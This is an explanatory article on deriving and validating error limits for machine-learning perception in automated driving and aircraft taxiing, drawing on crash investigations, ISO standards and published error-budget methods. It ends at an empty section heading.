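# Training and validating machine-learning perception to stay within error limits across known failure modes, such as optical illusions

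## What a perception component does and how its errors cause harm

A perception component is the part of an automated system that turns data from cameras, lidar or other sensors into statements about the world, such as "a pedestrian is ahead", "the lane bends left" or "the runway is clear". Its main part is usually a neural network, a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Ordinary software prepares the network's input and cleans up its output. Other parts of the system steer and brake based on these statements, so a perception error can cause a collision.

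The errors follow patterns. Low sun can wash out a camera image, and a component can mistake a shadow across the road for an obstacle or miss people in dark clothes against a dark verge. A failure mode is a recognisable kind of error that occurs with a particular kind of input or condition. Optical illusions, which are real scenes that appear to contain something that is not there, are one example. In a 2025 test, a camera-guided car drove into a wall painted to look like open road. Since every component has failure modes, engineers try to keep the error rate in each one within an error limit, the highest rate acceptable for the task. They list the conditions in which the component fails and train it to do better there. Then they validate it by testing it on data kept apart from training to show that it meets the limit in each condition.

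### From the image to the brakes

When a person crosses the road ahead of a car at night, the car's camera records the scene as a grid of brightness values. The detector, a neural network in the perception component, turns this image into a list of boxes, each with a class such as "pedestrian" or "vehicle" and a score between 0 and 1. Other software merges these boxes with the returns from radar and from lidar, which measures distance by timing laser pulses. A tracker links the boxes from successive images into one moving object and calculates its speed and heading. A prediction step extends the object's path a few seconds ahead. The planner compares that path with the car's own and changes the car's speed or course if the two cross. A controller then turns the new plan into steering and braking commands.

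The tracker lets this chain tolerate some errors. At ten images a second, a miss in one image leaves a gap of a tenth of a second, and the tracker can keep following the object across it. This tolerance does not extend to errors that persist or break the track.

Both happened in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the sequence from the car's logs. The car carried one lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and reported no sensor fault. Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software labelled her a vehicle. Over the next four seconds the label alternated between "other" and vehicle, then changed to bicycle. Each change erased her tracking history, so the prediction step treated her as stationary or, whenever a label held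 for a moment, as travelling along the next lane. The software never labelled her a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The predicted path did not put her fully in front of the car until 1.2 seconds before impact.

At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was about 74 metres away and travelling at 44.8 mph. Braking at the system's limit of 7 metres per second squared, it needed about 29 metres to stop (speed squared, divided by twice the deceleration), plus some allowance for the brakes to build up. After the delay, at 1.2 seconds before impact, it needed about 27 metres and had at most 23. Strictly speaking, this was a misclassification, since the component reported something at her position throughout. The effect was much the same as that of a miss, because the planner had no object in the car's path until the last moment.

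Perception systems can also miss objects entirely. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, involving Teslas using Full Self-Driving, the company's camera-only driver-assistance system. The concern is glare and airborne matter that degrade the camera image. Tesla's responses to the regulator revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. When that happens, the vehicle is missing from the planner's list of objects, so the planner treats the lane as empty.

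A false alarm passes through the same chain and makes the car brake for no reason. So many Tesla drivers complained of this that it became popularly known as "phantom braking". The typical report in NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) describes a loss of 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, with no vehicle ahead, and many mention sunny weather and shadows on the road. NHTSA counted about 25,900 reports, identified no collisions and closed the case in June 2026. Reports had fallen to 19 in 2025, after software updates in early 2022.

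Automatic emergency braking is harsher and has a worse record. Three of the 475 reports about two Honda models in NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) allege a crash. A separate investigation of about 3 million Hondas had gathered reports of 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents by April 2024, according to CBT News' *NHTSA investigates over 3 million Honda vehicles after 47 crashes reported*. These complaints may be linked to false braking, but the causes have not been established.

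False alarms also do harm indirectly, by leading designers to limit how the system responds to alarms, including true ones. Uber worried that its car would make extreme manoeuvres for hazards that did not exist, so its engineers had the software hold back the brakes for one second after it detected an emergency, while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. In Tempe, that second was nearly all the time left before the collision. When it ended, the design still ruled out full braking, because braking within the permitted limits could no longer prevent the collision. The car instead sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

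### Counting the errors

Engineers train a detector on images in which people have drawn a box around each object and labelled it. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers until its boxes agree with the human ones. A network can do well on images it has in effect memorised, so engineers have to count its errors on test data, a separate set of labelled images not used in training.

The detector proposes far more boxes than there are objects, and the software keeps only those whose score reaches a chosen confidence threshold. Recall is the share of the objects present that the detector found, and the miss rate is one minus recall. Precision is the share of the kept boxes that are correct. The table gives an example with invented counts for one detector and a test set with 1,000 pedestrians.

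| Confidence threshold | Found | Missed | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 970 | 30 | 400 | 970 / 1,000 = 97.0% | 970 / 1,370 = 70.8% |
| 0.5 | 940 | 60 | 110 | 940 / 1,000 = 94.0% | 940 / 1,050 = 89.5% |
| 0.8 | 850 | 150 | 15 | 850 / 1,000 = 85.0% | 850 / 865 = 98.3% |

Moving the threshold trades misses for false alarms without improving the detector. A supplier's recall figure is therefore of little use without the precision, and neither figure is of much use without the threshold. Precision also doesn't measure how often a car will brake unnecessarily. If these images came from twenty hours of driving, the 110 false alarms in the middle row amount to five or six an hour, which few drivers would tolerate.

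An average can also hide a high error rate in one condition. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 pedestrians appear in daylight and 100 at night, and that at a threshold of 0.5 the detector finds 873 of those in daylight and 67 of those at night. Overall recall is still 94 percent, but it is 97 percent in daylight and only 67 percent at night. Ordinary training tends to produce this pattern because it minimises the average error over all the training data, which sacrifices accuracy on rare cases to improve it on common ones. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) recommends dividing the operating conditions into scenarios, designing the training data to reach a set accuracy in each, and measuring each scenario's error rate separately.

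### The conditions a system is meant for

The operational design domain, the stated conditions in which the system is meant to work, determines which scenarios count. Under the 2016 US federal policy that introduced the term, it should include the speed range, road types, geographic area and environmental conditions. The NTSB recorded Uber's limits for its Tempe tests as a top speed of 45 mph, urban and rural roads but no highways, no heavy rain or snow, and no accumulated snow on the road. Uber set no restriction on lighting, so the domain included a pedestrian crossing in the dark.

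The traditional way to make a machine safe is to narrow the domain in which it operates. George Pappas, who chaired the National Academies committee, told Sara Frueh for *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) that safety engineers restrict the domain to reach a certain performance, while machine-learning researchers want a model that generalises to every environment.

Even within the domain, specific conditions in a scene can make the system react hazardously. These are called triggering conditions, and examples include low sun in the lens and a hard-edged shadow across a bright road. Neither example involves a broken part. Two documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) address hazards of this kind in road vehicles.

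ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). It deals with hazards that arise because a function runs as designed but is not good enough for the scene, or because people misuse it in foreseeable ways. An older standard, ISO 26262, deals with faults in electronics and software. ISO 21448 binds a carmaker or supplier only where a contract or regulation requires it.

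ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends both standards to components that contain AI, with guidance on safety requirements, datasets, testing and monitoring after release. Like those standards, it is voluntary. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", a document that ISO can issue ahead of a full standard.

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), by Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm, shows why the older standard, ISO 26262, is not enough. It examines a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways only. In its example, a car is travelling on a similar road close to a motorway, the perception component places it on the motorway, the car offers the feature and the driver accepts. Under ISO 26262, the analysis attached no special safety requirement to the function, on the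 ground that the driver remains responsible for using it in the right place. Under ISO 21448, the same severity and controllability ratings called for an assessment of the remaining risk. The hazardous error in this case is a false positive, in which the component detects a motorway where there is none, so false positives can be dangerous as well as misses.

### Fixing the component and protecting the system

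Developers can reduce the harm by improving the component through better training and stricter validation. They can also add safeguards for when it errs, such as a second kind of sensor, a monitor that detects degraded camera images, or a person ready to take over.

Systems need some protection against perception errors because nobody can train a component to make none. The National Academies committee gives several reasons. The signal itself can be ambiguous, as with a distant figure in fog, and cameras cannot see around corners. Training data have gaps and wrongly drawn bounding boxes. Networks also learn coincidental patterns; one system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background. Engineers cannot prove that such errors are absent, because the available mathematical guarantees cover only narrow classes of disturbance and do not scale to large networks, and no test set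 contains every possible image.

The best image classifier cited by the National Academies committee labels 97.0 percent of pictures correctly on ImageNet, a standard benchmark, while a common baseline for a safety-critical system is an error rate of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. The committee found that existing machine-learning methods alone cannot close this gap. The comparison is rough, partly because the 97.0 percent belongs to a 2019 model that sorts single pictures, while the committee made its assessment at the end of 2024. The one-in-a-billion figure also has no unit, so it could mean errors per image or per hour of operation, and it applies to the whole system, not to the detector. But the conclusion does not depend on these details, since a classifier that erred once in a thousand pictures would still have an error rate a million times too high.

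Improving the safeguards is probably not enough without also improving the component. If every layer of protection let through 3 percent of errors and the layers failed independently, it would take six layers to let through fewer than one error in a billion. Real layers do not fail independently. In Tempe, radar and lidar both registered the woman, but their returns went through the same classification and tracking software, which discarded her tracking history whichever sensor the data came from. The car's factory-fitted collision-avoidance system was off by design during Uber's tests. The last layer was the operator, who had spent about a third of the drive looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show.

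Another weakness of monitors is that many of them are perception components too. A detector that decides whether the car is still inside its operational design domain must recognise fog or darkness, and it will sometimes fail to. Tesla had such a monitor, meant to warn the driver when the cameras' view became poor. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, it gave no warning or gave one only just before impact. Tesla judged that an updated version might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA has since begun a fuller investigation, which covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

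In the National Academies committee's account, designers set a component's accuracy target by weighing the cost of collecting data, the error rate that results, and the cost and complexity of handling the remaining errors elsewhere in the design. They can accept a less accurate detector only as far as there is evidence that the other safeguards work in the same fog, glare or darkness.

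## Deriving an error limit from a safety target

A detector's miss rate does not by itself determine how many people get hurt. That also depends on how often the vehicle meets something it could hit, how long it has to notice, and what else would stop it. Engineers therefore start from the harm and work down to the detector:

1. They set the acceptance criterion, the level of risk that the whole system must not exceed, such as a number of severe injuries per hour of driving.
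2. They divide that risk among the hazards and give perception its share of each.
3. For each hazard they work out the dangerous error pattern, meaning how many misses, over what stretch of time, leave the vehicle unable to avoid the accident.
4. They calculate how often the detector may err on a single image if the pattern is to stay as rare as its share requires.

The result of the last step is the error limit, which the people who train the detector can measure directly.

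ISO 21448 covers overall risk criteria better than targets for parts of a system. It defines an acceptance criterion as one that represents the absence of an unreasonable level of risk. It also uses the term "performance target" for parts of a system but does not define it, as *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) points out. According to the summary in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), developers first identify the hazards, then set acceptance criteria for the remaining risk, and then choose tests that can show compliance. The criteria may be qualitative or quantitative, and Abbaspour and colleagues describe how developers split them into targets for each class of scenario.

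The standards give little guidance on how to turn a risk figure for the car into a performance figure for a component. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind BMW's first "eyes-off" system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The paper finds ISO 21448 vague on this step. ISO/PAS 8800, the companion document on AI, assumes the step has already been done.

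### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

In civil aviation, the developer assesses the worst credible effect of a failure, and guidance published by regulators gives the highest average probability allowed for an effect that severe (Pai, 2025, *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*). A "minor" effect, such as a slight reduction in safety margins or some discomfort for passengers, may occur once in 1,000 flight hours, and more severe effects must be rarer.

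For cars, ISO 26262 has tables that convert the severity, frequency and controllability of a hazard into a required level of engineering rigour, but it does not state the level of risk behind them. Werling and colleagues reconstruct that level as roughly 10⁻⁸ per hour for hardware in the most demanding class. This is close to the limit set by the principle of minimum endogenous mortality, which allows a technical system to add only a small fraction to the lowest natural death rate of any age group. They put that limit at 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour for someone who drives 400 hours a year.

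BMW chose a different principle, positive risk balance, which requires that switching the system on reduces risk on average:

k × (injury rate with the system) < (injury rate with human drivers)

Here k is a safety factor greater than one, and the condition must hold for injuries of any severity, for severe or fatal injuries, and for deaths. In an invented example, a billion hours of manual driving lead to 750 slight injuries, 140 severe ones and 10 deaths. Severe or fatal injuries therefore occur 1.5 times per 10 million hours, and the system's rate must stay below that figure divided by k. The company sets the criterion when it defines the product, along with the requirements of the UN regulation on automated lane keeping.

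The principle is easy to defend in public, but it has awkward consequences. The benchmark depends on the operational design domain, so a carmaker that restricts its system to roads where people rarely crash may face a stricter criterion. The comparison also excludes collisions that other road users cause and the system could not prevent. Because it compares totals, a car could pass despite being worse than a person at spotting stopped lorries in the dark, if it were sufficiently better at everything else.

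The permitted failure rate can be far higher when a driver supervises the system. Werling and colleagues give the example of a lane-keeping assistant that can steer only gently, which might acceptably fail once in 1,000 hours because a driver can correct a gentle drift.

### Twelve images of a No Entry sign

Pai, who works at NASA's Ames Research Center, extends the calculation to a single image. His example is a camera system that warns pilots when their taxiing aircraft approaches an area marked with a No Entry sign. A neural network looks for a sign in each image, and ordinary software decides from a series of images whether one is there. The system can also brake the aircraft, but Pai analyses only the warning. Pilots are supposed to see the signs themselves, so a missing warning counts as a minor failure, allowed at most once per 1,000 flight hours.

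A fault tree, a diagram of the smaller failures that can lead to a larger one, divides the allowance among the possible causes. The share for missed signs is 4 in 10,000 flights. An average flight passes two such signs, so the working target is half that, 2 in 10,000. Pai states this target per taxi operation, though it is in effect a rate per sign.

The time available for detection depends on the aircraft's speed. At 30 knots, or 15.4 metres per second, the aircraft covers 46 metres during the three seconds allowed for the pilot to react, and another 20 metres while braking at 6 metres per second squared. The network has to detect signs from up to 85 metres away. That leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, in which the network processes twelve images.

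The software confirms a sign if the network has detected it in at least six of the twelve, in any order. It fails when the network misses seven or more. Suppose that every image has the same probability p of a miss and that the misses are independent, so that missing one image makes it no more likely that the network misses the next. The number of misses then follows the binomial distribution, and the probability of failure is

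P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to i = 12

The term pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ is the probability of one particular arrangement of i misses and 12 − i detections. C(12, i) is the number of such arrangements, which is 792 for seven misses. The target sets the left-hand side to 0.0002, and p is the unknown.

| Miss rate per image | Signs not confirmed, per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.25 |
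| 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.124 | 2.0 |
| 0.20 | 39 |
| 0.50 | 3,872 |

The failure rate reaches the target at a miss rate of 0.124. Pai limits the miss rate measured in testing to 0.1, which is the same as requiring a recall of at least 0.9. He applies the 0.124 limit to the true miss rate over all the images the network will ever see, which nobody can know exactly. The gap between the two limits leaves room for measurement error.

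If misses are independent, a detector that misses one image in ten can support a warning system that misses one sign in 20,000. The improvement comes entirely from having twelve chances to detect each sign.

### When misses come together

The twelve images are not independent, as Pai acknowledges. They come from one camera in little more than a second, so they show almost the same picture. The network has no randomness or memory, so identical images always produce identical outputs. If snow covers half the sign in the first image, it still does in the twelfth, and a network that misses the sign in one will probably miss it in both.

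In the extreme case, the network would miss one sign in ten in all twelve images and detect the other nine in every image. Its miss rate per image would still be 0.1, but the system would fail at one sign in ten, 500 times the target.

Pai defends the assumption by saying that he uses it only to write the requirements. To verify the finished component, developers have to test it on real image sequences, with all their correlations, against every requirement, including the original one of 2 failures in 10,000. This defence is sound, because a component that passes the test on whole sequences is good enough however its misses are distributed. But the assurance then comes from that test, and the per-image limit is only a design goal. Pai also argues that the requirements meet the target by construction, since he derived them from it mathematically. That is true of the full set, which contains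 the target itself, but not of the per-image limit alone, because the network in the extreme case satisfies that limit and still misses the target.

Another of his requirements does relate to clustering. It caps the share of misses in a set of twelve images at 0.187, the mean plus one standard deviation for a detector exactly at the limit. The cap would be hard to apply to each set separately, because even a detector with independent misses at a rate of 0.1 would exceed it in about one set in nine.

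Conditions that make misses more likely, but not certain, are a more common problem than the extreme case. Suppose the network normally misses 9 percent of images, but misses half at the one sign in 1,000 where low sun shines into the lens. The average miss rate is 0.999 × 0.09 + 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0904, which passes. But the system fails at 0.25 in 10,000 normal signs and 3,872 in 10,000 sunlit ones. Weighted by how often each kind of sign occurs, these rates average about 4.1 in 10,000, twice the target, and the sunlit signs account for 94 percent of the failures.

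The average miss rate hides this because failures rise so steeply with misses. Doubling the miss rate from 0.1 to 0.2 multiplies the failure rate by almost 80, so a few bad encounters outweigh a great many good ones. The limit therefore has to hold in each condition. Engineers who want an overall figure should first calculate the failure rate for whole encounters in each condition and only then take the average:

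overall failure rate = Σ (share of encounters in condition c) × (failure rate in condition c)

The sum runs over all the conditions, and the shares add up to one.

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, expresses ISO 21448's idea of a quantitative acceptance criterion in a similar form. He weights each possible input by how often it occurs in the operational design domain and requires the component to behave acceptably on a large enough share of the weighted total. He adds that nobody can know these frequencies exactly for a setting as complex as road traffic, so every measured failure rate is an approximation. He also suggests other kinds of limits, such as a maximum number of successive errors or an even spread of errors across classes of input, either of which could have exposed the problem with the sunlit signs.

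The limit for a rare condition depends on how well the developers know what share of signs is seen in each condition. If exactly one sign in 1,000 is sunlit, the system can fail at 17.5 percent of sunlit signs and still meet the target, which corresponds to a miss rate of about 0.41. But at an airport where the main taxiway faces the evening sun and one sign in ten is sunlit, the same system would fail at about 175 signs in 10,000. Applying the limit of 0.124 in every condition avoids this, because the system then meets the target whatever the mix of conditions, provided that misses within each condition are independent. The developers then have to reach 0.124 in low sun as well, and collect enough images there to show it. Using the same limit everywhere still seems the better default unless there is good evidence for the shares.

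Little research has examined whether a target met under one condition is also met under another. None of the earlier work reviewed in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* addresses this question.

### Fourteen misses behind a stopped car

*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) builds the averaging over conditions into a template for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. The template, called the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP), divides the permitted probability of a crash among "hazardous misperception patterns". Each pattern combines a driving scenario, such as approaching a stopped car, with the sequences of errors that could cause a crash in it.

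Part of the budget has to cover crashes that fit none of the patterns. Salay and colleagues suggest estimating that part from a US catalogue of crash scenarios that accounts for 99.4 percent of reported light-vehicle crashes, which would leave 0.6 percent. The estimate assumes that automated cars crash in the same ways as human drivers.

For each pattern, the template multiplies three probabilities: that the scenario occurs, that the detector produces the dangerous sequence of errors in it, and that a crash follows. Only the second depends on the detector, and the template uses the averaging formula to split it by condition, such as poor light or crowded scenes. When developers retrain the detector, they need only measure its error rates again and recalculate, without changing the rest of the argument.

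In the worked example, a car approaches a stopped car at 40 km/h. PointPillars, a network that finds objects in lidar data, runs ten times a second and passes its detections to a tracker, which loses the stopped car after nine consecutive misses. Salay and colleagues used physics and simulation to find how long the approaching car can go without the track and still avoid a crash. The worst moment comes 19.65 metres from the stopped car, when comfortable braking has slowed the approaching car to about 7.9 metres per second. If the planner then treats the road as clear and accelerates as hard as it can for 0.48 seconds, the car reaches 9.4 metres per second with 15.5 metres left. Emergency braking, at the modest 2.86 metres per second squared assumed for this car, needs nearly all of that distance. At ten frames a second, those 0.48 seconds amount to five more misses, so it takes fourteen consecutive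 misses to cause a crash.

The approach lasts at most 55 frames. The calculation is the same as Pai's, with fourteen misses out of 55 instead of seven out of twelve. It overstates the danger because it counts fourteen misses anywhere in the approach, and scattered misses do not make the tracker lose the car.

Salay and colleagues measured the miss rate on KITTI, a public dataset recorded around Karlsruhe in clear summer daylight. They treated scenes with more than ten objects within 40 metres as a separate, crowded condition.

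| | Normal scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 0.052 | 0.045 |
| Upper bound on miss rate, 99% confidence | 0.067 | 0.110 |
| Upper bound on probability of 14 misses | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |
| Upper bound on share of scenes | 0.973 | 0.043 |
| Contribution to the total | 1.12 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.86 × 10⁻⁵ |

The total is about one dangerous sequence in 10,000 approaches. Crowded scenes contribute 89 percent of it, even though the detector missed slightly fewer cars in them than in normal scenes. They contribute so much because the sample has only 67 crowded frames, which leaves the true miss rate very uncertain. Testing more crowded scenes might lower the bound without any change to the detector.

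Salay and colleagues assume that the car approaches a stopped car every 500 metres and that every dangerous sequence ends in a crash. They arrive at a crash probability of at most 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame, which is a tenth of a second of driving. At 40 km/h the car would approach 80 stopped cars an hour, and the bound would allow a crash about every 125 hours. That is too high to justify releasing a car, although the case study is a demonstration with cautious assumptions and the real rate could be much lower.

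The calculation also assumes that misses are independent. Salay and colleagues concede that this fails for unusual cars, where one miss probably means the detector will miss the car in every later frame too. If one stopped car in 10,000 were of a kind the detector never recognises, this alone would double the bound. But their template allows a different formula for each condition. For instance, rain may disturb each frame separately, while a car that reflects poorly causes the same problem in every frame.

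Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, reused the stopped-car case with a camera-based detector. They sorted driving images into ten groups by weather, scene, time of day and image quality, and found detection unreliable in two. One of these consisted of dark, low-contrast images of city streets on clear nights. They excluded both groups from the operational design domain, so the detector need not meet any limit in those conditions, but the car needs a monitor that recognises them.

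For the remaining groups, Salvi and colleagues' bound on the crash probability was still more than 2,000 times that of Salay and colleagues. The detectors and data differ, but much of the gap arises because Salvi and colleagues counted every missed image of a car ahead as a crash, whereas Salay and colleagues required fourteen missed images.

### Spreading the requirement over several sensors

Some error limits are too strict for any single detector to meet. The BMW framework shows how such limits arise and what developers can do about them, using illustrative figures rather than data from the real car. In its main example, the vehicle ahead steers around a car that has stopped partly in the lane. The automated car meets this situation once every 50 hours. If it fails to react, it always collides, and one collision in ten is fatal. A car that never reacted would therefore cause one death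 every 500 hours.

Werling and colleagues allot this hazard one death per billion hours, a tenth of the human fatality rate in their example. Dividing by the other factors gives the permitted probability of failing to react:

10⁻⁹ / (0.02 × 1 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷

The system may fail in 5 of every 10 million encounters, and perception can fail no more often than that.

Other hazards in the framework do not lead to an error limit. A tree falls between the car and the vehicle ahead so rarely, about six times in a billion hours, that the developers accept the risk without having the car react. Automatic lane changes would need a failure rate that looks unrealistically low for the planned sensors, so the developers drop the feature.

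For the partly blocked lane, the framework uses separate camera, lidar and radar channels, and the car makes an emergency stop when at least two of them signal for it. If each channel fails with probability p, independently of the others, at least two fail with probability 3p² − 2p³. This stays below 5 in 10 million if each channel fails in no more than about 4 of every 10,000 encounters, which is about 800 times the failure rate allowed for a system with only one channel.

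As with repeated images, the gain depends on the channels failing independently. Radar and lidar can both have trouble telling a stationary object from the background, so both may miss a stopped car. If this happened in only one encounter in 100,000, the system would fail 20 times as often as allowed, however well the channels otherwise performed. Under the framework, developers limit this problem by training the channels on separate datasets, measuring their failure rates for the specific scenario, and running track experiments to find influences that affect more than one channel. They model the effect of any shared influence on the channels jointly, but the calculation still omits causes that nobody has identified.

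The framework also replaces the count of hits and misses with the distance at which each channel detects the obstacle. A late detection may still prevent the collision or reduce its speed, so counting it as a miss would exaggerate the risk. A simulation draws many random combinations of speed, detection distance, braking error and other factors, and estimates how often people would be injured.

In the worked example, the first run gave about 1.1 severe or fatal injuries per million hours from this one scenario, more than seven times the human rate for all scenarios together. The car's speed turned out to be the main factor in the risk, so the developers restricted how much faster it could drive than traffic in the neighbouring lanes instead of tightening the limit on the detectors. The limit for a component can thus change during development, as developers alter the rest of the system or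 move part of the risk budget from one hazard to another.

### Separate limits for misses and false alarms

The vote among three channels also keeps a single channel's false alarm from stopping the car. False alarms still need their own limit because they create a different hazard. A miss can occur only when an object is present, so its limit is a probability per encounter. A false alarm can occur at any point in the drive, so its limit is more naturally expressed as a rate per hour. Werling and colleagues accordingly write separate requirements for avoiding collisions in a given scenario and for avoiding unnecessary hard braking.

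The same kind of division gives the limit for false alarms. Suppose that unnecessary braking may cause one severe injury in 100 million hours. Suppose also that another vehicle follows closely for a tenth of the driving time, that hard braking then leads to a collision one time in ten, and that one such collision in 100 causes a severe injury. The car may therefore brake hard for no reason once in 10,000 hours, or once in 360 million images at ten images a second. A detector that produces five or six false alarms an hour exceeds this rate by a factor of more than 50,000, so the software cannot brake on every detection. It has to wait for several detections in succession, or until another sensor detects the same object, which leaves less time to react, as Uber's one-second delay did.

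Pai's example has the same tension. If the software required five detections out of twelve instead of six, the highest tolerable miss rate would rise from 0.124 to about 0.17. But suppose an object beside the taxiway makes the network report a sign in 5 percent of images. Even if these errors were independent, the change would raise false warnings from 0.11 to 1.8 per 10,000 sets of images. Pai leaves false alarms to future work and assumes that nothing in the scene resembles a No Entry sign. He accepts that this makes his requirements too optimistic.

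Many false alarms and misses do no harm, so a limit on all of them can direct effort to the wrong ones. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) measures the seriousness of a false alarm by the total speed the car would lose to a phantom object that persists over time, and that of a miss by the hardest braking the missed object would require. On two public driving datasets, between 65 and 93 percent of errors fell below the chosen thresholds for a critical error. The share depends on those thresholds, and Kaul and colleagues recommend the measures for finding and ranking failures, not as a substitute for tests in which the whole system drives.

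Each hazard leads to its own requirements, so two limits for the same component can conflict, and Burton describes the task as optimisation. Developers can adjust the confidence threshold or the required number of detections until both limits hold. If no setting satisfies both, they need a better detector, another sensor or a narrower operational design domain.

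## Using human sight as the standard

A limit derived from accident risk sets how often a component may err, but not how much frost, blur or noise it should be able to handle. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) uses human sight to set that amount. It requires the component to recognise an object in an altered image if people still can.

The idea goes back to an earlier paper from the same group, *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2020). They added random noise to a street photograph and ran YOLOv4, a widely used object detector, on both versions. According to a formula that models human eyesight, nobody could see the noise. Yet in the noisy version, the detector labelled a sign as a traffic light and found a car it had missed in the clean one. The detector's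 answer should stay the same when people cannot see a change, but if the change is visible, somebody has to measure how much of it people tolerate.

### Measuring what people tolerate

For the 2022 paper, Hu and colleagues chose the image changes using CV-HAZOP, a checklist of 1,470 ways computer vision can go wrong. They kept the 954 entries that a change to a single image could represent and matched them with effects from two image-editing libraries. The experiment used eight effects: frost, brightness, contrast, defocus blur, random noise, JPEG compression and two kinds of colour change.

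The setting of an effect is a poor measure of its strength. Brightening a dark photograph may reveal a car, while the same amount of brightening hides a car in a photograph that is already bright. Hu and colleagues therefore measure the visible change, Δv, between the original and the altered image:

Δv = 0, if people cannot see the change or if it improves the image

Δv = 1 − VIF, otherwise

VIF (visual information fidelity) estimates how much of the original image's visual information survives. It equals 1 for a perfect copy, so Δv runs from 0 (no harm) to 1 (no information left). A poster of the same title by Hu, Marsso and colleagues illustrates the scale with artificial frost. The change is minimal at a Δv of 0.005 and still reasonable at 0.71, but at 0.96 people can no longer recognise the object.

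About 2,000 people took part through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern to limit further processing in the brain, and the participant chose "car" or "not car". The researchers used 1,000 pairs of original and altered photographs for each effect. Five people judged each picture, giving 80,000 answers in all, and nobody saw two versions of the same photograph.

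The researchers then sorted the altered pictures by Δv. They found the threshold for correct answers, where people's accuracy fell significantly below their accuracy on the originals, and the threshold for consistent answers, where people started to judge the altered picture differently from the original.

| Effect | ImageNet: correct | ImageNet: consistent | CIFAR-10: correct | CIFAR-10: consistent |
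|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

CIFAR-10 images are tiny and already look blurred, and people's accuracy fell sooner on them. The thresholds therefore apply to only one kind of image, and a carmaker would have to repeat the experiment with pictures from its own cameras. Hu and colleagues argue that the results carry over to new images of the same kind, because two random subsets of their data produced much the same curves as the full set. This is weak evidence, since each subset contained 60 percent of the data.

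### The two requirements

Correctness preservation compares the component's accuracy on altered and original images:

accuracy (altered images up to the "correct" threshold) ≥ accuracy (originals)

Prediction preservation compares its answers on altered images with its own answers on the originals:

agreement (altered images up to the "consistent" threshold) ≥ agreement (barely altered images)

"Barely altered" means the 5 percent of images with the smallest Δv. They serve as the baseline because even a trivial alteration may change a few of a model's answers, so perfect agreement may be impossible.

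A small example in the paper shows how the requirements differ. ResNet50, a standard image classifier, recognised the car in one of three original photographs and in two of six brightened versions. Its accuracy stayed at one third, so it preserved correctness. But it gave the same answer as for the original in only five of the six brightened versions, compared with all three of the most mildly changed images, so it failed to preserve its predictions. Developers can run the prediction check on any recorded footage because it needs no human labels, but a model can pass it by repeating the same wrong answers.

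Neither requirement limits the error rate. A component that labeled every picture "not a car" would in principle meet both, because its answer would never change. The requirements can therefore only supplement an error limit derived from accident risk.

Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95 percent confidence. The shortfalls on ImageNet photographs were small. Under random noise, for example, ResNet50's accuracy fell from 99.53 to 99.08 percent. On CIFAR-10, the worst model's accuracy fell from 99.36 to 91.33 percent when the contrast changed. The tests also revealed weaknesses that an existing benchmark had missed. One model ranked second of seven for accuracy on compressed images but last for giving the same answers as before compression.

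No model passed, but this result is less damning than it sounds because the test is almost impossible to pass. The data must show with 95 percent confidence that a model loses no accuracy at all. ResNet50's measured loss under noise was 0.45 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.61. At that level of uncertainty, a model would have to score about one point higher on noisy images than on clean ones, which is impossible for a model that already gets 99.53 percent of the clean ones right. The human thresholds are more lenient, since the tolerated range extends until the data show that people do worse. A fairer test would allow models a small loss, say half a point, and use enough images to show that the true loss is smaller.

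### From car photographs to object detectors

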